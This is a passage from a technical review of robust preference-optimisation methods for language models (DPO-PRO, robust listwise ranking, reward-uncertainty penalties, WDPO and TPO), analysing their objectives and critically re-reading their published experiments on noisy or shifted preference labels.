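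Label flipping also covers different shifts from reweighting. KLDPO's adversary can only reweight existing training pairs, so the method guards only against shifts toward preferences that some pair already expresses. A label-flipping adversary can introduce the opposite preference anywhere, but only with probability ρ. If users reverse their preference on every medical question after release, the flip probability there is 100%, so an uncertainty set with ρ = 0.1 does not include that change.

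### Soft labels in DPO-PRO

Kim and colleagues let the permitted change depend on how certain each label is. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a soft label q, an estimate of the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2. Developers can get one by averaging several annotators' votes, querying a judge model repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores into a probability. The adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

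(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q).

This is a chi-squared set for a single label. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at one end of the interval. If the model favours response 1, the adversary lowers the probability to q − √(ρq(1 − q)). If the model favours response 2, the adversary raises it to q + √(ρq(1 − q)). The result is clipped to between 0 and 1. Training uses the ordinary loss with this worst-case probability in place of q.

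The change is equivalent to a penalty on the absolute margin, scaled by the distance between the two probabilities. The penalty is strongest for uncertain labels, as these values for ρ = 0.1 show.

| Soft label q | Model's best probability, ordinary loss | Model's best probability, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 70% | 70% | 56% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |

At this radius, DPO-PRO treats every soft label between 35% and 65% as a tie. The calculation uses only the pair itself, so it adds almost no computation and avoids the bias that KLDPO's weights have in small batches.

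Most preference datasets have one hard label per pair, so q is 0 or 1, the interval has zero width, and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε if more robustness is needed. With ε = ρ = 0.1, the result is close to the label-flipping loss above with a flip probability of 0.195.

Soft labels don't remove the influence of outliers either. Suppose a judge model assigns 95% probability to the wrong answer and the policy favours the other answer, with m = −3. The ordinary soft-label loss gives this pair a coefficient of 0.90. DPO-PRO raises the probability to 100%, which increases the coefficient to 0.95.

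Kim and colleagues defend the focus on labels by arguing that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, so uncertainty about these shrinks as the data grows, while people still label inconsistently. This is a good argument about sampling error, but it doesn't cover users who ask different questions after release. Collecting more prompts from the old source wouldn't help with those questions.

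### What the DPO-PRO experiments measure

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback with soft labels from a reward model, Eurus 7B. They added noise by mixing each soft label q* with its opposite:

q = (1 − α) · q* + α · (1 − q*).

The table gives the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the dataset's chosen response, judged first by a reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini.

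| Method | Reward model, α = 0 | Reward model, α = 0.3 | Reward model, α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| "DrDPO" | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
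| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues state that DPO-PRO beats the baselines on the reward-model measures at every noise level. This is wrong for α = 0.3, where all three versions of DPO-PRO lose to both baselines. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO wins only at α = 0.6.

DPO-PRO does better at α = 0.6 because it learns less from the data. Mixing with α above one half puts every soft label on the wrong side of 50%, so a method that learns from the data learns the opposite of what it should. At α = 0.6, all the soft labels lie between 40% and 60%, and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 treats labels in that range as ties. Its best policy is therefore the reference policy, with a margin of zero on every pair. Stopping training early might have worked as well.

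The "DrDPO" baseline is also ambiguous. The appendix gives its objective as β′ log E[exp(ℓ/β′)], which raises the weight of high-loss pairs, as KLDPO does. The published Dr. DPO has the opposite sign. If the code follows the appendix, the table compares DPO-PRO with worst-case weighting, which would then have done surprisingly well under moderate noise. If it follows the published method, the moderate-noise result is consistent with Dr. DPO's earlier results on wrong labels.

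A second experiment used data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions that decide which mothers should get a personal call, given requests such as "prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries". A judge model compared each of 9,500 pairs of functions ten times, which produced real soft labels. Without added noise, DPO had a win rate of 55.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With noise added at α = 0.3, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%.

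The rise is suspicious because noise adds no information. At α = 0.3 all the soft labels lie between 30% and 70%, so DPO-PRO treats most of them as ties or near-ties and probably stays close to its starting model. If that model was already good at the task, more noise would help by preventing DPO-PRO from changing it. A win rate for the starting model would show whether this happened.

### Rankings of several responses

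Some datasets rank several responses to each prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The first response is chosen from the whole list, the second from those that remain, and so on, each with a probability proportional to exp(reward). Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, let the adversary replace the recorded ranking with another one with probability at most ρ. The loss becomes

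(1 − ρ) · L(recorded ranking) + ρ · L(worst ranking),

where L is the Plackett–Luce loss. Four responses have 24 possible rankings and eight have 40,320, but there is no need to try them all. The worst ranking is always the model's own order turned upside down. Whenever a higher-scored response stands directly before a lower-scored one, swapping them raises the loss, so the loss is highest when the scores run from lowest to highest. With two responses, the formula reduces exactly to ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

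Restricting the adversary in this way also reduces the number of examples needed in theory to get within ε of the best robust loss. With log-linear policies, it takes about 1/ε² examples, compared with about 1/ε⁴ for the total-variation version of DPO. This is because the worst-case ranking depends on only one list, while the worst-case weights depend on the whole dataset and are biased when computed from a batch.

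Wu, Qian and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They corrupted training rankings either by swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest scores ("near-tie") or by promoting a lower-ranked response to first place ("top-rank"). The results for Qwen3 8B are Kendall rank correlations with the original rankings of responses to held-out prompts, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. "Listwise" is the Plackett–Luce loss without an adversary.

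| Training rankings | DPO | Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Listwise | Robust listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Robust listwise, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% near-tie | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 100% near-tie | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% top-rank | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
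| 100% top-rank | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

This is one of the few direct tests of worst-case weighting on corrupted preferences. KLDPO and the total-variation method do better than DPO on the original data and with near-tie errors, but they do worse with top-rank errors, by a margin that grows with the share of corrupted rankings. We would expect this pattern if both methods raise the weight of badly wrong labels. The pattern is absent on the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, where KLDPO beats DPO when 40% of the rankings have top-rank errors (0.263 against 0.244).

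The robust listwise method outperforms DPO mostly because it uses whole rankings. Promoting a lower-ranked response to the top of a list of four leaves the order of the other three unchanged. If each lower-ranked response is equally likely to be promoted, only two of the six comparisons are reversed on average, but the label for the top response is always wrong. A method that trains on the chosen response and one rejected response therefore relies mainly on the part of the ranking that the promotion corrupts.

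The adversary itself adds little except in the most extreme case, where every ranking has a top-rank error. At ρ = 0.05, it raises the correlation by 0.043 in that case and by 0.005 to 0.008 under moderate corruption, but lowers it by 0.015 on the original data. At ρ = 0.1, the robust version does worse than the ordinary listwise loss in nine of the ten comparisons across the two models. The differences are small and the published table has no standard errors, so the useful range of ρ is uncertain and probably narrow.

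In another experiment, the current policy generated the responses during training and a reward model ranked them. For Qwen3 8B, the reward model ranked the trained model's answer above the starting model's on 67.2% of prompts with two responses per list, 65.6% with four, and 71.9% with four and ρ = 0.05. All three percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 test prompts and a standard error of about three points, so the gain is encouraging but not conclusive.

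If the model completely contradicts a ranking, that ranking is already the worst one, so the two terms of the loss are equal and the outlier keeps all of its ordinary influence.

### A penalty on rarely compared responses

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, place the uncertainty on rewards. If the estimated reward of response y is r̂(y) and its error is at most κ(y), the worst possible reward is r̂(y) − κ(y). The best policy for these lower rewards is

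π_robust(y|x) ∝ π_DPO(y|x) · exp(−κ(y)/β).

Developers can therefore apply the correction to a trained DPO model without retraining it. With β = 0.1, if one response's error bound is 0.2 higher than another's, the correction lowers the first response's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 7.4.

The error bound comes from a graph whose points are the responses to one prompt. Two responses are connected if they have been compared, and more comparisons make the connection stronger. A response with few or weak connections has a large κ. If every response is connected to every other, at least indirectly, the true rewards provably lie within these bounds with high probability.

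In the usual preference dataset, each prompt has only two responses, compared once. By symmetry both have the same κ, so the penalty cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The method makes a difference only when a prompt has several responses and some have been compared more often than others.

The graph counts comparisons and ignores their results, so a flipped label leaves κ unchanged and still distorts r̂. The penalty partly protects against a wrong label on a rarely compared response, because it lowers that response's probability whatever the label. It protects less against an attacker who submits the same false comparison a hundred times, because the repetitions count as evidence and make κ smaller.

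Ahmed and colleagues first tested the method in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment, with safe and risky actions and very uneven numbers of comparisons. When they doubled the randomness of the environment, the robust policy had a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated the constraints 73% less often. This matches the theory well, because rare comparisons were the problem in this environment.

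The language-model test is much weaker. It used Qwen2.5 0.5B and replaced the graph with a score based on the difference between two responses' log-probabilities. Accuracy on Anthropic's HH data stayed at 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.67. The average difference in log-probability rose from 22.0 to 23.1 under the strongest penalty, although a method designed to be cautious should presumably reduce it. The language model was not tested under distribution shift or with flipped labels.

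### Moving data points

Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), the second method of Xu and colleagues, keeps every pair's weight fixed but lets the adversary shift the pairs' content, as long as the average distance shifted stays within the radius ρ. Finding the worst shift exactly is too hard with a language model, so WDPO approximates it with a penalty on the gradient of the loss.

The reason for a gradient penalty is that a small change δ in a data point z changes its loss by about ∇_z ℓ · δ. If the mean squared length of the changes may not exceed ρ², the largest possible increase in the average loss is approximately

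ρ · √[(1/n) Σ ‖∇_z ℓ_i‖²].

Here the gradient is taken with respect to the data, not the parameters. A policy has a low penalty if its losses don't change much when the data change slightly.

In the linear case, the margin is a weighted sum of feature differences with weight vector w, and the penalty becomes ρ‖w‖ times the root mean square of σ(−m). The penalty shrinks the weights and pushes up the margins of individual pairs. The extra push on a pair is proportional to σ(−m)² · σ(m), which goes to zero as the model contradicts the label more strongly. In the ten-pair example, the push is 0.043 for the flipped pair and 0.053 for each of the others. WDPO therefore doesn't amplify a flipped pair as KLDPO does. But the objective still includes the plain DPO loss, so the flipped pair keeps its ordinary coefficient of 0.95.

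The approximation also narrows what the method protects against. Xu and colleagues define a data point as a prompt, two responses and a label, so their ambiguity set can in principle include changed labels. But a gradient describes small changes in continuous quantities, such as the model's internal representation of a text, and not a label switching from one response to the other. The method's stated purpose, however, is to handle changes in preferences.

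### Labels, prompts and groups together

TPO (2026), short for tri-level preference optimisation, combines three adversaries with separate radii. One flips labels as described above, one changes the numerical representation of the prompt, and one reweights groups of pairs. In every training step, TPO

1. shifts each prompt's representation in the direction that raises the loss, with a penalty on large shifts,
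2. computes the label-flipping loss of each group on the shifted prompts and raises the weight of groups with high losses, and
3. updates the policy with the weighted sum of the group losses.

The group weights must stay within a set total-variation distance of the groups' shares in the training data. The proven bound on the parameter error shrinks as n^(−1/4), as it does for KLDPO, but here n is the size of the smallest group.

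The main test resembles Xu and colleagues' experiment with fear and anger. The training labels came from a reward that was 80% fear and 20% anger. The test environments changed the proportions of six groups, replaced a word in the prompt with a synonym, reversed the mixture to 20% fear and 80% anger, or did all three. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, no shift | Changed preferences | All three shifts | Llama 3.2 1B, no shift | Changed preferences | All three shifts |
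|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 88.8 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 90.6 | 88.3 | 88.3 |

TPO has the highest average accuracy in every environment. Dr. DPO does worse than plain DPO throughout, as we would expect from a method that concentrates on what the policy already fits. On Qwen, WDPO loses two points when there is no shift and gains one to two points when there is, which is a normal tradeoff for robustness. On Llama, it does worse than plain DPO in all five environments. The comparison doesn't include KLDPO.

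The shift in preferences is milder than it sounds. Plain DPO loses only two to four points when the reward changes from mostly fear to mostly anger, so the two rewards must agree on most of the test pairs. A benchmark in which half the labels changed would be a harder test.

TPO's gains over DPO also differ between model families. The last column averages over all four shifted environments.

| Model | Gain without a shift | Average gain with a shift |
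|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 5.2 |

For the Qwen models, most of the benefit appears only under a shift, which is good evidence of robustness. The Llama models gain at least as much without a shift, so TPO seems to have improved their training in general. The results for individual components also suggest a general improvement. On the small Qwen model, the prompt component alone raised accuracy under changed preferences to 85.0, while the label component, which addresses this shift directly, reached only 83.3. Changing the prompt's representation during training is a known way to reduce overfitting, and that may matter more here than how closely the adversary matches the shift.

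The methods hardly differ on the six-benchmark leaderboard that Xu and colleagues used. For Llama 3.2 1B, the averages were 28.3 for DPO, 28.0 for WDPO, 28.8 for TPO and 29.0 for Dr. DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, plain DPO scored 19.5% on competition mathematics, compared with 3% in the earlier run by Xu and colleagues. The two papers used different training data and β values, but the gap supports the suspicion that a faulty DPO baseline in the earlier paper made KLDPO's advantage look too large.

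Outliers can regain some influence through TPO's group weights. In the emotion data, the smallest group has 3% of the pairs, but its weight can rise to 23% at the largest group radius tested, 0.2. This multiplies the influence of every pair in the group, including mislabelled ones, by almost eight. Like other worst-group objectives, TPO would give this extra weight to a small group with many wrong labels.

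*TPO* also reports a test of the label component alone on Llama 3.2 1B, with 10% to 40% of labels flipped. With random flips, rDPO did best, and TPO was generally better than plain DPO and close to Dr. DPO. The researchers then flipped the pairs with the largest reward differences. Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, but TPO overtook all the other methods at high ones.

That reversal is plausible even though TPO gives contradicted pairs their full coefficient. If the policy learns the wrong preference from the flipped labels, Dr. DPO suppresses the correct pairs. TPO instead limits how far the policy fits the flipped pairs and leaves the correct ones at full strength. The comparison was somewhat unfair to rDPO, because the researchers tuned its assumed flip rate only up to 20%, half the highest rate in the test.
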